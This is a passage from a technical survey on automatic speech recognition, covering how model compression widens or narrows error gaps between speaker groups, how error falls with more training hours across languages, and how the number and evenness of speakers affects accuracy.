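The learning rate's effect on reliability bias also depended on the dataset. The bias changed least in models trained on the two English datasets and increased more in German models than in French ones. Kinyarwanda models showed no clear trend, but their results were widely scattered.

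### Compression of larger speech models

*Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, a more recent paper, found that pruning can also widen gaps in full transcription. The researchers tested systems that combine Whisper's encoder, which converts audio into a numerical representation, with a language model of about 3 billion parameters. They removed the encoder's top layers two at a time, each time retraining the small component that connects the encoder to the language model. They trained on Common Voice English and used Fair-Speech for the main test.

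The table gives word error rates (WERs) for the system with the largest encoder (32 layers). It includes Black speakers, who had the highest error throughout, and Asian speakers, the study's comparison group.

| Layers removed | All speakers | Black speakers | Asian speakers | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 27.2% | 13.7% | 13.5 points | 1.99 |
| 2 | 21.1% | 28.1% | 13.1% | 15.0 points | 2.15 |
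| 4 | 25.2% | 34.3% | 16.3% | 18.0 points | 2.10 |
| 6 | 32.0% | 42.8% | 22.2% | 20.6 points | 1.93 |
| 8 | 37.6% | 51.0% | 26.5% | 24.5 points | 1.92 |

Removing two layers slightly improved the overall WER but raised Black speakers' WER by 0.9 points. A developer who checked only the overall figure would have concluded that the smaller model was better for everyone. With the two smaller encoders, the same change raised the overall WER by 2.3 and 10.8 points, so the developer would have easily noticed the damage.

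After eight layers were removed from the largest system, its gender gap grew from 3.3 to 11.1 points, with higher error for men. This gap runs in the opposite direction from the one in the English keyword models. Gender gaps on Fair-Speech are unusually large, but the result still indicates that pruning can widen a gap that disadvantages men as well as one that disadvantages women.

The gap between age groups narrowed because the oldest speakers, who started with the highest error, lost less accuracy than the rest. In Common Voice Dutch, men's WER stayed about 1.3 times as high as women's while the overall WER rose from 11.8% to 21.4%, so the absolute gap grew.

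The researchers also added a small set of trainable weights to the language model. This lowered the WER for every ethnic group, but more for the groups with low error. Before any pruning, the overall WER fell from 21.6% to 17.7%, while the ratio between Black and Asian speakers' WERs rose from 1.99 to 2.20. They trained each version only once, so they could not check how much the gaps would vary between training runs.

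In *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) set half the weights to zero in five sizes of Whisper, from 39 million to 1.55 billion parameters, without further training. This is closer to the keyword study than removing whole layers is. In the largest model, the WER on Fair-Speech rose by 7.89 points for Black speakers and 0.43 points for Asian speakers. If each error takes five seconds to correct, the difference between the groups more than doubled, from about 30 to 64 seconds of extra work per minute of speech.

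The ratio between the highest and lowest group WER, however, shrank in smaller models. It fell by 56% in the smallest model and rose by 58% in the largest. This appears to contradict the keyword study, where pruning widened gaps more in lighter networks. The reason may partly be that the keyword study compared groups' success scores, while Ginjala and colleagues compared error rates.

Results for the smallest encoder in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* show that whether a gap grows or shrinks can depend on how it is measured. Removing two layers raised the WER from 17.9% to 28.9% for Asian speakers and from 36.3% to 49.1% for Black speakers. The ratio of Black to Asian speakers' WER fell from 2.03 to 1.70, but the absolute difference rose from 18.4 to 20.2 points. The natural logarithm of the ratio of Asian to Black speakers' accuracy (100 minus WER) also rose, from about 0.25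 to 0.33.

Quantization, which compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, had different effects. Ginjala and colleagues found few significant changes for any ethnic or accent group in 8-bit versions of Whisper, and they cite a 2024 study by Ferraz in which gender gaps also stayed roughly stable at 8 bits. At 4 bits, one method made the smallest model produce many more transcripts with long repeated phrases or far too many words. The share of such transcripts rose from 4.6% to 30.3% for speakers with a Kanuri (West African) accent, though this group had only 66 clips.

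Distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, narrowed the error ratio between groups in 21 of 27 comparisons. But it also raised overall error in all 27, so the narrower ratio did not benefit the worse-served speakers.

Lin and colleagues note that compression can also reduce bias by limiting how much information about a speaker's group a model can encode. In one study they cite, pruning rows of weights reduced bias more consistently than other methods. That study examined models' internal representations rather than their error rates, so it does not show that pruning makes recognition more equal. Overall, the evidence gives good reason to measure each group's accuracy again after compression, but it does not support a general rule about how the gap will change.

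### Whether more clips and speakers protected the English models

The keyword study's results for English raise the possibility that more data makes a pruned model less likely to develop a gender gap. Hutiri and colleagues suggest that English did better because its datasets had more clips and speakers for each keyword. They add that speakers and clips were also better represented across keywords in the validation and test sets. Their explanation is plausible, since a network that has learned a word from many voices may depend less on the particular weights that pruning removes.

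Pruning increased reliability bias more, and by less predictable amounts, in German models than in French ones, even though the German set is 13% larger and the two sets have very similar proportions of keywords, genders and splits. As the researchers acknowledge, this is a reason to doubt that the number of clips is the main protection against such increases.

The results for Google Speech Commands are also hard to explain by the amount of training data. Its models were among the least affected by pruning, although it has only about half as many clips as the English keyword set and about 30% of them are from women. It has about 26,700 training clips from women, fewer than the German set (34,728) or the French set (31,127). The balanced batches may have helped, but they did not add any new recordings of women.

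Google Speech Commands has about 2,990 clips per keyword and German has about 2,440, so a threshold between those figures might separate stable datasets from unstable ones. But with only five datasets, many such rules would fit, and this one would not explain why French was more stable than German.

The English models may have been stable for other reasons. Volunteers recorded the words in Google Speech Commands one at a time, so its clips do not have the cutting errors of words extracted from sentences. Its words may also be easier to tell apart. Neither explanation applies to the English keyword set, but that set has by far the most data. The models trained on the two datasets may have been stable for different reasons, or something about English itself may have helped.

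The Kinyarwanda dataset has the fewest clips and about a tenth as many speakers as the others. Kinyarwanda is also a Bantu language, while English, German and French are Indo-European. The number of clips alone probably does not explain the much lower accuracy for Kinyarwanda. The French dataset has 62% fewer clips than the English one without a comparable loss of accuracy, and the Kinyarwanda dataset has only 29% fewer than the French. The small number of speakers is a more plausible cause, but the language and the quality of the extracted clips could also have contributed.

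The small number of speakers also makes the advantage for Kinyarwanda-speaking women hard to interpret. If a few women with clear recordings supplied many of the clips, the models could score higher for women in this dataset but not for Kinyarwanda-speaking women in general.

The study compared existing datasets and did not vary clips, speakers or language one at a time, so it cannot show how much a language would gain from more recordings or from more people. Dataset representation was explicitly not its focus. The English data would allow a better test. Researchers could cut the English set to about 1,530 clips per keyword while keeping as many speakers as possible, then build a second set of the same size from a tenth as many speakers. Comparing the first reduced set with the full one would mainly show the effect of fewer clips, and comparing the two reduced sets would show the effect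 of fewer speakers.

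## The amount of training speech and error rates across languages

Researchers can measure how much extra training speech helps by training the same model on one language several times, with more speech each time. In *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?*, Akera, Nafula and colleagues (2025) did this for Kinyarwanda. They fine-tuned eight copies of Whisper large-v3, each on a different amount of speech, from 1 to about 1,400 hours. The recordings were about health, government, finance, education and farming. They tested every copy on the same 1,000 clips.

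### The learning curve

The table gives most of their results. The character error rate (CER) has the same formula as WER but counts characters instead of words. The formula for the last column is explained below.

| Training speech | WER | CER | WER from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4% | 25.4% | |
| 1 hour | 47.6% | 17.0% | 24.2% |
| 50 hours | 12.5% | 3.3% | 12.5% |
| 100 hours | 10.9% | 2.8% | 11.1% |
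| 200 hours | 9.8% | 2.6% | 9.9% |
| 500 hours | 8.2% | 2.2% | 8.5% |
| 1,000 hours | 7.7% | 2.0% | 7.6% |
| 1,400 hours | 7.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% |

Training on one hour of speech slightly raised the word error rate but cut the character error rate by a third. Increasing the training speech from 1 hour to 50 hours removed about three quarters of the word errors, while increasing it from 1,000 to 1,400 hours lowered the word error rate by only half a percentage point.

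Error falls quickly at first because the early hours of speech contain the language's sounds, spelling rules and most common words many times over. Later hours mostly repeat them. The remaining mistakes tend to involve rare words, names and unusual pronunciations, each of which may occur only once in many hours. *The Limits of Data Scaling* (2025) describes a similar pattern in the output of multilingual recognisers, where nearly all the word pieces a model uses in most languages appear within about two hours of audio.

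A power law often describes the later part of such a curve:

error = a × hours^(−b)

Here a is the error that the formula gives for one hour, and b determines how fast error falls. The results at 50 and 1,400 hours give

b = ln(12.51 / 7.14) / ln(1,400 / 50) ≈ 0.17

and a is about 24. Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^(−0.17), or 0.89, so it removes about 11% of the errors. Halving the error takes about 60 times as much speech.

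The formula is within 0.3 points of every measured WER between 50 and 1,400 hours, but at one hour it gives about half the measured error. It could also be wrong for much larger amounts of speech, because a pure power law falls towards zero. *Efficient Scaling for LLM-based ASR* (2025) describes a version with an added constant for the loss that more data cannot remove. Inaudible words and mistakes in the test transcripts could both contribute to this remaining loss.

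*Decoding the decoder* (2026), a study of speech decoding from brain signals, points out that power laws also assume that new data resemble the old. A crowd-sourced corpus may violate this assumption if a recruitment campaign brings in different speakers.

### Two languages on the same curve

Suppose two languages follow the Kinyarwanda curve, one with 50 hours of training speech and the other with 1,000. The table shows the WER calculated for each language with its current hours, with 50 more hours, and with twice its current hours.

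| | Smaller language | Larger language | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 12.51% | 7.56% | 4.95 points | 1.66 |
| 50 more hours each | 11.13% | 7.49% | 3.64 points | 1.49 |
| Twice as many hours each | 11.13% | 6.72% | 4.41 points | 1.66 |

Adding 50 hours of training speech to each language lowers the error rate by 1.4 points in the language with less data and by less than 0.1 points in the one with more. If the training speech for both grows by the same percentage, the absolute difference between their error rates shrinks but the ratio stays the same.

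A few minutes of training speech can improve a model's transcription of a language it has never learned to transcribe. Zolkepli (2026), in *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text*, fine-tuned 24 models on 50 languages with little data. Fine-tuning on 25 clips per language, about two and a half minutes of speech, lowered Whisper-small's mean character error rate (CER) from 65.7% to 38.4%. The CER was 16.9% with up to 1,000 clips per language and 14.4% with up to 4,000. Going from 25 clips to 50 removed 17% of the errors, while raising the limit from 2,000 to 4,000 removed about 6%, partly because many of the languages did not have 4,000 clips.

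### Error by hours in recognisers for hundreds of languages

Recognisers that cover many languages can be used to test whether error rates are higher for languages with less training speech. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from Meta for more than 1,600 languages. The table gives results for the largest version with a language-model decoder, grouped by hours of transcribed training speech.

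| Training speech per language | Languages | Mean CER | Languages with CER below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 hours | 249 | 3.1% | 236 (95%) |
| 10 to 50 hours | 881 | under 5% | 841 (95%) |
| Under 10 hours | 546 | 18.0% | 195 (36%) |

Languages with under 10 hours of training speech do much worse, but those with 10 to 50 hours reach the 10% error threshold as often as those with more. This is consistent with accuracy improving steeply at first and then leveling off as training speech increases.

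The groups also differ in the kind of recordings they contain. One source of training and test data, which covers more than 1,000 languages, consists mainly of clean readings of religious texts. Another, which Meta commissioned for languages with little or no existing data, contains spontaneous and often noisy speech. One version of the model had a mean CER of 3.1% on the religious readings and 20.8% on the commissioned recordings. Harder recordings may therefore explain some of the disadvantage of the languages with the least training speech.

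Error rates follow an even less regular pattern in a more recent system. *MoLGE* (2026) reports a model trained on 13,758 hours of speech in 495 languages. Its character error rate (CER) was 23.4% for languages with under 10 hours, 15.6% for those with 10 to 50, and 18.0% for those with more than 50. More speech is unlikely to have caused the increase between the last two groups. The groups contain different languages, and probably different mixtures of recordings.

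Error also varies widely among languages with almost the same amount of data. Keren and colleagues fine-tuned separate models for 11 languages with 5 to 10 hours of speech each. Dhivehi and Eloyi, a language of Nigeria, both had 7.6 hours, but the best CER was about 5% for Dhivehi and 29% for Eloyi.

### Plateaus and conflicting results for Kinyarwanda

Nahabwe, Kagumire and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages*, fine-tuned four kinds of model on 13 languages, using 1 to 400 hours of speech. For some languages, adding more speech soon made little difference to the word error rate (WER). With W2v-BERT, a model pre-trained on 4.5 million hours of untranscribed speech, the WER for Akan, a language of Ghana, was 30.2% after 20 hours and 30.3% after 100. For Ewe, spoken in Ghana and Togo, it fell only from 34.4% to 32.2%. Afrikaans, by contrast,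 reached 3.2% after 50 hours.

The Afrikaans recordings are of people reading aloud, while the Akan ones are conversations, which contain hesitations and unfinished sentences. Despite their different designs, all four models had a WER between 28% and 31% for Akan with 100 hours of training speech. This similarity makes it more likely that the recordings or transcripts limited accuracy than that any one model did.

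Their results for Kinyarwanda are much worse than those of Akera and colleagues with the same number of hours.

| | Akera and colleagues | Nahabwe and colleagues | Nahabwe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whisper large-v3 | Whisper-small | MMS |
| Parameters | 1.55 billion | 244 million | 1 billion |
| Recordings | Competition dataset on five topics | Common Voice | Common Voice |
| WER at 50 hours | 12.5% | 49.0% | 28.4% |
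| WER at 200 hours | 9.8% | 32.4% | 19.4% |

Model size probably explains only part of the difference between the two Whisper results. When Zolkepli fine-tuned Whisper-small and large-v3 on the same 50 languages, their mean WERs were 49.2% and 41.5%, far less than a threefold difference. The test recordings probably also matter a lot. Akera and colleagues acknowledge that their Kinyarwanda test clips had little background noise or variety of speakers, while Common Voice volunteers record on their own devices wherever they are.

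The MMS figure may be too favourable because MMS was trained on about 2,000 hours of the Common Voice recordings, possibly including some of the test clips. Nahabwe and colleagues left two other models out of the Kinyarwanda test because those models had been pre-trained on the Common Voice recordings.

The slope of the curve also differs. Between 50 and 200 hours, b is about 0.17 for Whisper large-v3 and 0.30 for Whisper-small, so doubling the data removes 11% of the errors in one study and 19% in the other. The 11% figure therefore may not hold for another model or corpus, even in the same language.

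### Different error at matched hours

*How Architecture, Typology, and Adaptation Strategies Shape ASR for Low-Resource African Languages* (Muchai, Chege and colleagues, 2026) compared six languages using equal hours of training speech. At 150 hours, the character error rate (CER) with MMS ranged from 18% for Kikuyu to 37% for Somali. By 450 hours, no language had improved by more than about one percentage point.

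But these hours include repeats of the same audio during training. The researchers had only 235.5 hours of Maasai, and four of the six languages had less than 450 hours. Repeats help less than new recordings. Zolkepli found that training on up to 1,000 clips per language, played three times, gave a CER 9.7 points lower than training on up to 100 clips played 24 times. Kikuyu and Dholuo had more than 450 hours and still improved by only about a point. This may be because the researchers trained only MMS's adapters, which are small sets of weights for each language.

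The ranking of languages by error rate also depended on the model. Somali had the highest error rate with MMS, but with Phi-4, a Microsoft model built on a language model, its CER with 150 hours of training speech was 26%, compared with 35% for Kikuyu.

### Transcript quality, topics and written text

Akera and colleagues also trained Whisper on 270 hours of Kikuyu and measured a mean WER of 30.3%, about three times their Kinyarwanda figure at 200 hours. They examined the 2,187 test clips with a WER of at least 40% and labelled 38.6% as having noisy or unclear reference transcripts. If a reference is wrong, a correct output counts as an error. The label also covered very short transcripts with high WER, so some of these references may have been correct. They found no cause for the high WER in nearly half of the clips they examined.

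The topic of the training speech can matter more than the number of hours. Muchai and colleagues added 38 hours of agricultural recordings to 200 hours of general Kikuyu speech. On the Kinyarwanda curve, 38 more hours would remove about 3% of the errors, but Phi-4's CER on agricultural speech fell by up to 83%. MMS improved on recordings from the same collection as the added speech, but its CER on another agricultural set rose from 32% to 56%.

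Written text can sometimes make up for missing speech. Nahabwe and colleagues added a simple language model, trained on written text, that estimates how likely each word is after the previous four. For Luganda, W2v-BERT had a WER of 32.0% with the language model after 5 hours of speech, compared with 39.8% without it after 200 hours. For Bambara, the language model raised the WER at 20 hours from 36.8% to 50.2%, perhaps because the text did not resemble the spontaneous speech in the recordings.

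### Pre-training and related languages

The hours used for fine-tuning are only part of the speech a model has learned from. According to *Whisper-Based Speech Transcription from Videos Across Multiple Languages for Cross-Cultural Understanding* (2026), Whisper's training data had 23,446 hours of Mandarin and 688 of Hebrew. Nahabwe and colleagues give a figure of about 5.4 hours for Swahili.

To measure how much pre-training helps, Zolkepli trained some models from random starting weights on the same 50 languages. Their CERs were 60 to 77 points higher than those of the pre-trained versions. Before fine-tuning, Whisper large-v3 had a CER of 32.4% on the 17 languages it officially supports and 59.6% on the other 33. Among languages written in the Latin alphabet, Whisper's advantage for supported languages disappeared after one pass through the new training data, but some other models kept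 an advantage of about 3 to 5 points. Unequal pre-training therefore seems to matter most when developers use a model without fine-tuning it.

Starting with adapters trained on a related language can reduce errors. MMS had no adapters for Maasai or Kalenjin, so Muchai and colleagues started with those for the closely related Samburu and Sabaot. This lowered the CER by 6% to 20% compared with new adapters. Belonging to the same broader language family was a weaker predictor of accuracy in Zolkepli's experiments. Before fine-tuning, one large model's CER was about 10 points lower for languages with a supported relative than for those without, but after fine-tuning the difference was less than 2 points.

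Fine-tuning a model on several languages together often led to higher error than fine-tuning a separate copy for each language. In Zolkepli's study, separate copies lowered one model's character error rate by 2.8 points on average. Muchai and colleagues found that separate training was better in 10 of 12 cases, although joint training helped Whisper with Somali.

Buitrago, Pareras and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Lingual Transfer in Paralinguistic Speech Tasks*, propose a way to compare the value of another language's data with that of the target language's own:

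transfer = gain from adding N clips of the other language / gain from adding N clips of the target language

A value of 1 means that data from the other language is as useful as extra data from the same language, and a negative value means that it makes the model worse. The researchers calculated this value for 44 Common Voice languages on two tasks other than transcription. For recognising a speaker's gender, most values were close to 1. For checking whether two clips came from the same person, fewer than 9% of language pairs had a positive value. Russian and Belarusian data each improved the model's results in the other language more than extra data in that language did, with values of 1.35 and 1.46, while German and Portuguese data each made the results in the other language worse. The same calculation for transcription would show which languages are worth combining.

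### Writing systems and word length

A model cannot write characters that its vocabulary lacks, so Zolkepli had to add hundreds of characters to two models with limited vocabularies. After fine-tuning, these models had a mean character error rate (CER) of 24.6% for languages in the Latin alphabet and 38.2% for languages in other scripts. The difference was much smaller for models that could already write any script.

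A model may also output text in the wrong script, which makes nearly every character an error. Keren and colleagues found that specifying the language and script lowered one model's mean character error rate on Common Voice from 11.8% to 7.9%, without additional training speech.

Longer words raise WER even when a model recognises individual letters equally well. If each letter has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, a five-letter word has a 10% chance of containing an error and a ten-letter word has an 18% chance. Nahabwe and colleagues reported similar CERs for Luganda and Lingala with MMS at 100 hours, 10.0% and 8.3%, but WERs of 47.1% and 24.0%. Luganda attaches markers for subject, tense and object to its verbs, so long words probably explain part of the difference. Reporting CER alongside WER helps identify such cases.

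### Examples per keyword

Keyword spotters can learn a new word from very few recordings if they start from a network already trained on many other words. Mazumder, Banbury and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Keyword Spotting in Any Language*, trained a network to recognise 760 common words in nine languages. For each new keyword, they kept that network fixed and trained only a small final layer, using five recordings of the keyword and 128 of other words. The average F1 score was 0.75 for 180 new keywords in the same nine languages and 0.65 for 260 keywords in 13 languages absent from the network's training.

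Models that started from networks trained on a single language had an average F1 score of only 0.58. The multilingual network was also trained on more recordings in total and had a larger final layer, so the variety of languages may not explain all of the improvement.

*Plug-and-Play Multilingual Few-shot Spoken Words Recognition* (Saeed and Tsouvalas, 2023) describes a method that recognizes new words without further training. A network turns each example into an embedding, averages the embeddings for each word, and assigns a new clip to the word with the closest average. In tests with 25 words to choose from, accuracy with one example per word was 66% for Kinyarwanda and 71% for Swedish. With five examples per word, it rose to 87.6% and 88.9%, narrowing the gap from 5 points to 1.3. A single example reflects one person's voice and microphone, and averaging several reduces their influence.

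However, accuracy can differ between languages with similar numbers of training examples. Mazumder and colleagues trained a nine-language network on roughly 1,700 to 2,000 clips per word in every language. Its accuracy on other clips of those words was 87.6% for Catalan, which had the fewest training clips per word, and 79.0% for English. It was 73.6% for Kinyarwanda, which had slightly more training clips per word than English and also had the lowest accuracy in the four-language keyword study.

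## The number of speakers and how evenly they contribute

Clips from one person are similar in pitch, accent and speaking rate, and usually in microphone and room. The hundredth clip may add new words, but it gives a model almost no new information about how other people sound.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. Take a measurable property of speech, such as average pitch, and use the average over a set of clips to estimate the average for the whole population. If everyone in the set contributes equally, the variance of the estimate is

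variance = B / number of speakers + W / number of clips

Here B is the variance between people and W is the variance between clips of the same person. If both equal 1, the variance of the average is 1/1 + 1/100 = 1.01 for a hundred clips from one person and 1/100 + 1/100 = 0.02 for one clip from each of a hundred people. A hundred clips from one person give about the same variance as one clip from each of two people, which is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

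A neural network learns much more than averages, so these figures do not predict its error rate. It can also learn accidental patterns. If one person recorded most of the clips of a keyword, features of that person's voice help the network identify the word during training but are useless when anyone else says it.

### The effective number of speakers

When people contribute unequally, the first term of the formula becomes B multiplied by the sum of the squared shares, where a speaker's share is the fraction of clips that he or she recorded. The effective number of speakers is 1 divided by that sum:

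effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the shares of the n speakers. The result, called the effective number of speakers, is the number of equally active speakers who would give the same variance between people. If 100 speakers record 1% of the clips each, the effective number is 100. If one of them records half the clips and the other 99 share the rest equally, the sum of the squared shares is 0.5² + 99 × (0.5/99)², or about 0.2525, and the effective number is the reciprocal of that, about 4.

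Squaring each speaker's share of the clips gives the most active speakers most of the influence on the effective number of speakers. If one speaker has share p, the effective number stays below 1/p², however many other people take part. For example, it stays below 100 if one person contributes 10% of the clips.

*Neyshekar* (2026), which describes a new Persian corpus of the same name, reports effective numbers of speakers based on hours of audio. The Persian part of Common Voice 26.0 has 4,338 speaker IDs but only about 70 effective speakers, and nearly two thirds of the IDs have less than a minute of speech. The new corpus has 190 contributors and about 46 effective speakers. Common Voice has 23 times as many IDs but only about 1.5 times as many effective speakers.

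The Gini coefficient, which Jahani and colleagues calculated for Pashto, measures how unequally speakers contribute, regardless of how many there are. It is higher for Persian Common Voice than for the new corpus (0.871 against 0.657), even though Common Voice has more effective speakers. If two people each recorded half of a corpus, its Gini coefficient would be 0, the best possible value, but a model trained on it would learn from only two voices.

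The effective number of speakers is also useful when calculated for each group separately. In *SDS-200* (2022), a corpus of Swiss German, one speaker recorded 10,368 of the 11,739 clips (88%) from the canton of Valais, so the effective number of speakers for Valais is at most 1.3.

The effective number also has limits. A person with a single clip adds almost nothing to it, even if that clip is the corpus's only example of an accent. Ten members of one family count the same as ten strangers. Any errors in the speaker IDs also distort the effective number.

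### French speech from 2 to 6,756 speakers

In *Some voices are too common*, Maison and Estève (2023) examined how unevenly people contribute to the French part of Common Voice 12.0, then tested how the number of speakers affects accuracy. The official training set had 499,535 clips from 6,756 speakers. One person recorded 32,504 clips, or about 7%, and the ten most active speakers recorded 25%.

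These figures are enough to put a ceiling on the effective number of speakers. The sum of squares is smallest if the other nine of the top ten contributed equally, at about 2.05% of the clips each:

0.065² + 9 × 0.0205² ≈ 0.0080

The effective number of speakers therefore cannot exceed about 125. Maison and Estève add that 1% of speakers recorded half of the clips and 10% recorded three quarters, which lowers the maximum to about 108. The validation and test sets are much more even, with no more than eight clips per speaker.

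The experiment used a Wav2Vec2 model pre-trained on 7,739 hours of French and fine-tuned copies of it on different sets of 50,000 clips (about 71 hours per set). Some sets had 2, 10, 100, 1,000 or 6,756 speakers. The more speakers a set had, the lower the word error rate (WER) on the official test set, which reached 13.4% with all 6,756. Random samples of the training set, which had about 5,275 speakers, gave 13.7%. Adding speakers from the validation set brought the total to 9,500 and the WER to 13.3%. That last gain of 0.1 points is no larger than the uncertainty in the random samples' result, which was also 0.1 points.

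Two smaller sets kept all 6,756 speakers, one with a single clip from each and the other with up to three. Models trained on them did about as well as models trained on 50,000 clips from a small number of speakers. The one-clip set had less than a seventh as many clips, roughly 10 hours of audio.

Selecting clips by volunteers' votes did not improve on a random sample. Clips with no votes against them gave a WER of 13.7%, and those with the most votes in favour gave 13.9%. Clips that volunteers had rejected gave 16.7%. Maison and Estève suggest that a less strict rejection process would enlarge the corpus.

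### Training on one gender, age group or accent

Maison and Estève also built sets of 50,000 clips from particular groups of speakers. The table gives the WERs for women and men in the test set after training on each one.

| Training set | Speakers | Women | Men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | about 5,275 | 16.3% | 14.3% | 2.0 points |
| Women only | 598 | 16.9% | 15.3% | 1.6 points |
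| Men only | 598 | 17.7% | 14.7% | 3.0 points |
| Half women, half men | 598 | 17.0% | 14.6% | 2.4 points |
| Equal shares by gender, age and accent | 1,079 | 16.1% | 14.3% | 1.8 points |

Training only on women's speech gave women a higher WER (16.9%) than training on a random sample in which most of the clips came from men (16.3%). Partly because of results like this, Maison and Estève recommend maximising the number of speakers rather than demographic diversity. But the random sample had nearly nine times as many speakers as the single-gender sets, so the effect of gender cannot be separated from the effect of having more speakers.

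Comparing the three sets of 598 speakers removes most of this problem, and the gender mix did affect the gap in that comparison. The difference between women's and men's WER was 1.6 points after training on women only, 2.4 after training on both and 3.0 after training on men only. Compared with the mixed set, leaving out either gender raised that gender's WER by 0.7 points, while giving a gender all the clips instead of half changed its WER by only 0.1 points. The women-only set therefore narrowed the gap almost entirely by making the model worse for men.

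Women had a higher WER than men even when the model was fine-tuned only on women's speech. Maison and Estève attribute this to pre-training on recordings mostly of men. Fine-tuning on 71 hours of speech may not be enough to undo the effect of thousands of hours of pre-training.

The differences between these sets are small, and the researchers appear to have trained only one model on each. The sets may also differ in their effective number of speakers. Women recorded about 11% of the training clips, or roughly 55,000, so the women-only set must contain nearly all of these clips, including all or almost all of those from the most active women. There were far more clips from men to choose from.

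Accent had a larger effect than gender. In sets of 432 speakers each, training on regional and foreign accents instead of the standard accent of France lowered the WER for accented speakers from 19.5% to 17.6%. It raised the WER for standard speakers from 12.8% to 14.0%, so the gap between the two groups fell from 6.7 points to 3.6, even though some clips in the accented set were repeated to reach 50,000. Training on the random sample gave a slightly lower WER for accented speakers, 17.4%, but that sample had about 12 times as many speakers.

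Balancing the groups may partly make up for having fewer speakers. The training set with equal shares of each group had about a fifth as many speakers as the random sample but the same average WER across the groups, 14.8%. However, the difference in speakers is smaller than the random sample's count of 5,275 suggests. The random sample keeps roughly the same speaker shares as the full training set, so its effective number of speakers is only about 100.

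The sets with 6,756 and 9,500 speakers had a lower WER than the random sample for every group. Maison and Estève present this as a way to make models fairer, but a lower WER for every group does not necessarily mean a smaller gap between groups. They report only the average WER across groups for these sets, 14.4% and 14.3%, so the effect on the gap is unknown.

### More people or more minutes from each

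*More Speaking or More Speakers?* (Berrebbi, Collobert and colleagues, 2022) varies the number of speakers and the number of hours separately, using LibriSpeech recordings. It compares two ways of learning from untranscribed audio. In self-training, a model learns from a small amount of transcribed speech, transcribes the untranscribed audio, and then trains on its own transcripts as well. In self-supervised pre-training, a model first learns to fill in hidden stretches of untranscribed audio, and developers then fine-tune it on the transcribed speech.

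The table gives the WER on LibriSpeech's harder validation recordings for models that also used about 108 hours of untranscribed speech from 260 people. The pre-trained model is the smaller of the study's two versions.

| Transcribed speech | Speakers | Minutes per speaker | Self-training | Self-supervised pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 24 | 25 | 28.3% | 47.4% |
| 10 hours | 120 | 5 | 23.2% | 44.3% |
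| 10 hours | 251 | 2.4 | 23.0% | 43.9% |
| 50 hours | 120 | 25 | 14.4% | 35.4% |
| 50 hours | 251 | 12 | 14.0% | 33.7% |

With 10 hours of transcribed speech, increasing the number of speakers from 24 to 120 removed 18% of the errors under self-training and 7% under self-supervised pre-training. Going from 120 to 251 speakers made little difference under either method. Recording 25 minutes instead of 5 from each of the 120 speakers helped much more, lowering the self-training word error rate from 23.2% to 14.4%.

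One likely reason self-training depends more on the number of transcribed speakers is that its errors feed back into the training data. A model that has learned from only 24 voices makes more mistakes when transcribing unfamiliar ones, and then trains on those mistakes. Self-supervised pre-training, which does not use transcripts in its first stage, depended more on the amount of untranscribed audio. With 10 hours of transcribed speech, the larger pre-trained model's average WER fell from 49% to 23% when the untranscribed speech increased from about 100 hours to about 400.

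The levelling off after 120 speakers may not apply to other datasets. LibriSpeech's audiobook readers probably differ less from each other than volunteers with a range of accents and microphones do. In the French experiment, error was still falling between 1,000 and 6,756 speakers.

### Unfamiliar accents and voices

More recent experiments have tested whether the number of speakers still matters for large multilingual models. In *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*, Yong, Pratap and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter version of Meta's MMS on speakers who all had the same accent, then tested it on other accents. For English, they trained on Americans and tested on non-native speakers. For Spanish, they trained on Mexicans and tested on speakers from Spain. For Mandarin, they trained on speakers from Anhui province and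 tested on speakers from seven other parts of China.

The table gives character error rates (CERs) on the unfamiliar accents. The total amount of training speech is the same within each row.

| Language and training speech | 5 speakers | 10 speakers | 15 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, 5 hours | 17.3% | 15.9% | 15.7% |
| Spanish, 5 hours | 7.8% | 7.5% | 7.2% |
| Mandarin, 2.5 hours | 60.3% | 51.6% | 39.9% |

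For Mandarin, 10 minutes of speech from each of 10 people gave a lower error rate than 30 minutes from each of 5, even though the total was 50 minutes shorter. For English and Spanish, most of the improvement came from the first few additional speakers.

Yong and colleagues also trained English models on up to 40 hours of speech from just one American. As the hours increased, the CER kept falling for American test speakers but stayed at about 20% for non-native ones, so the gap between the two groups widened. More recordings from the same speakers could also widen gaps in languages such as Kinyarwanda, where Common Voice has about two hours of audio per speaker ID.

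Adding a few other accents to the training speech made little consistent difference when the number of speakers stayed the same. For English, the researchers replaced up to 4 of 20 Americans with people from countries such as Ireland and Canada. The test included none of the added accents, so the result suggests only that a few speakers with one accent do little to improve recognition of a different accent. This is consistent with the French result, where training on accented speakers improved recognition of accented speakers.

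The contrast can be much greater for languages with very little data. In *How I Built ASR for Endangered Languages with a Spoken Dictionary*, Bartley and Ragni (2025) studied Manx, a Celtic language of the Isle of Man with about 2,200 speakers, using an older type of recogniser that does not need pre-training. When trained on 102 minutes of speech from more than ten people, the recogniser had a WER of 35% to 59% across three test sets, compared with 79% to 98% when all 102 minutes came from one person. Training on only 16 minutes from that person gave a slightly lower WER on every test set than training on all 102.

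The single speaker was reading literature, while the larger group's recordings covered the same kinds of speech as the tests, so the number of speakers cannot be the only cause of the difference. Another Manx set had more than ten speakers, but one had recorded most of it. Training on 16 minutes of these clips gave a WER between 96% and 99%, although the short length of each clip probably contributed.

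Bartley and Ragni fine-tuned Whisper large-v3 on 39 hours of Cornish read aloud by one person. The WER was 7.7% on similar readings and 72.6% on a short interview with someone else. The interview was also conversational, which makes transcription harder. Still, a developer who tested only on readings from the same source would greatly overestimate how well the model worked for other Cornish speakers.

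### Experiments with artificial voices

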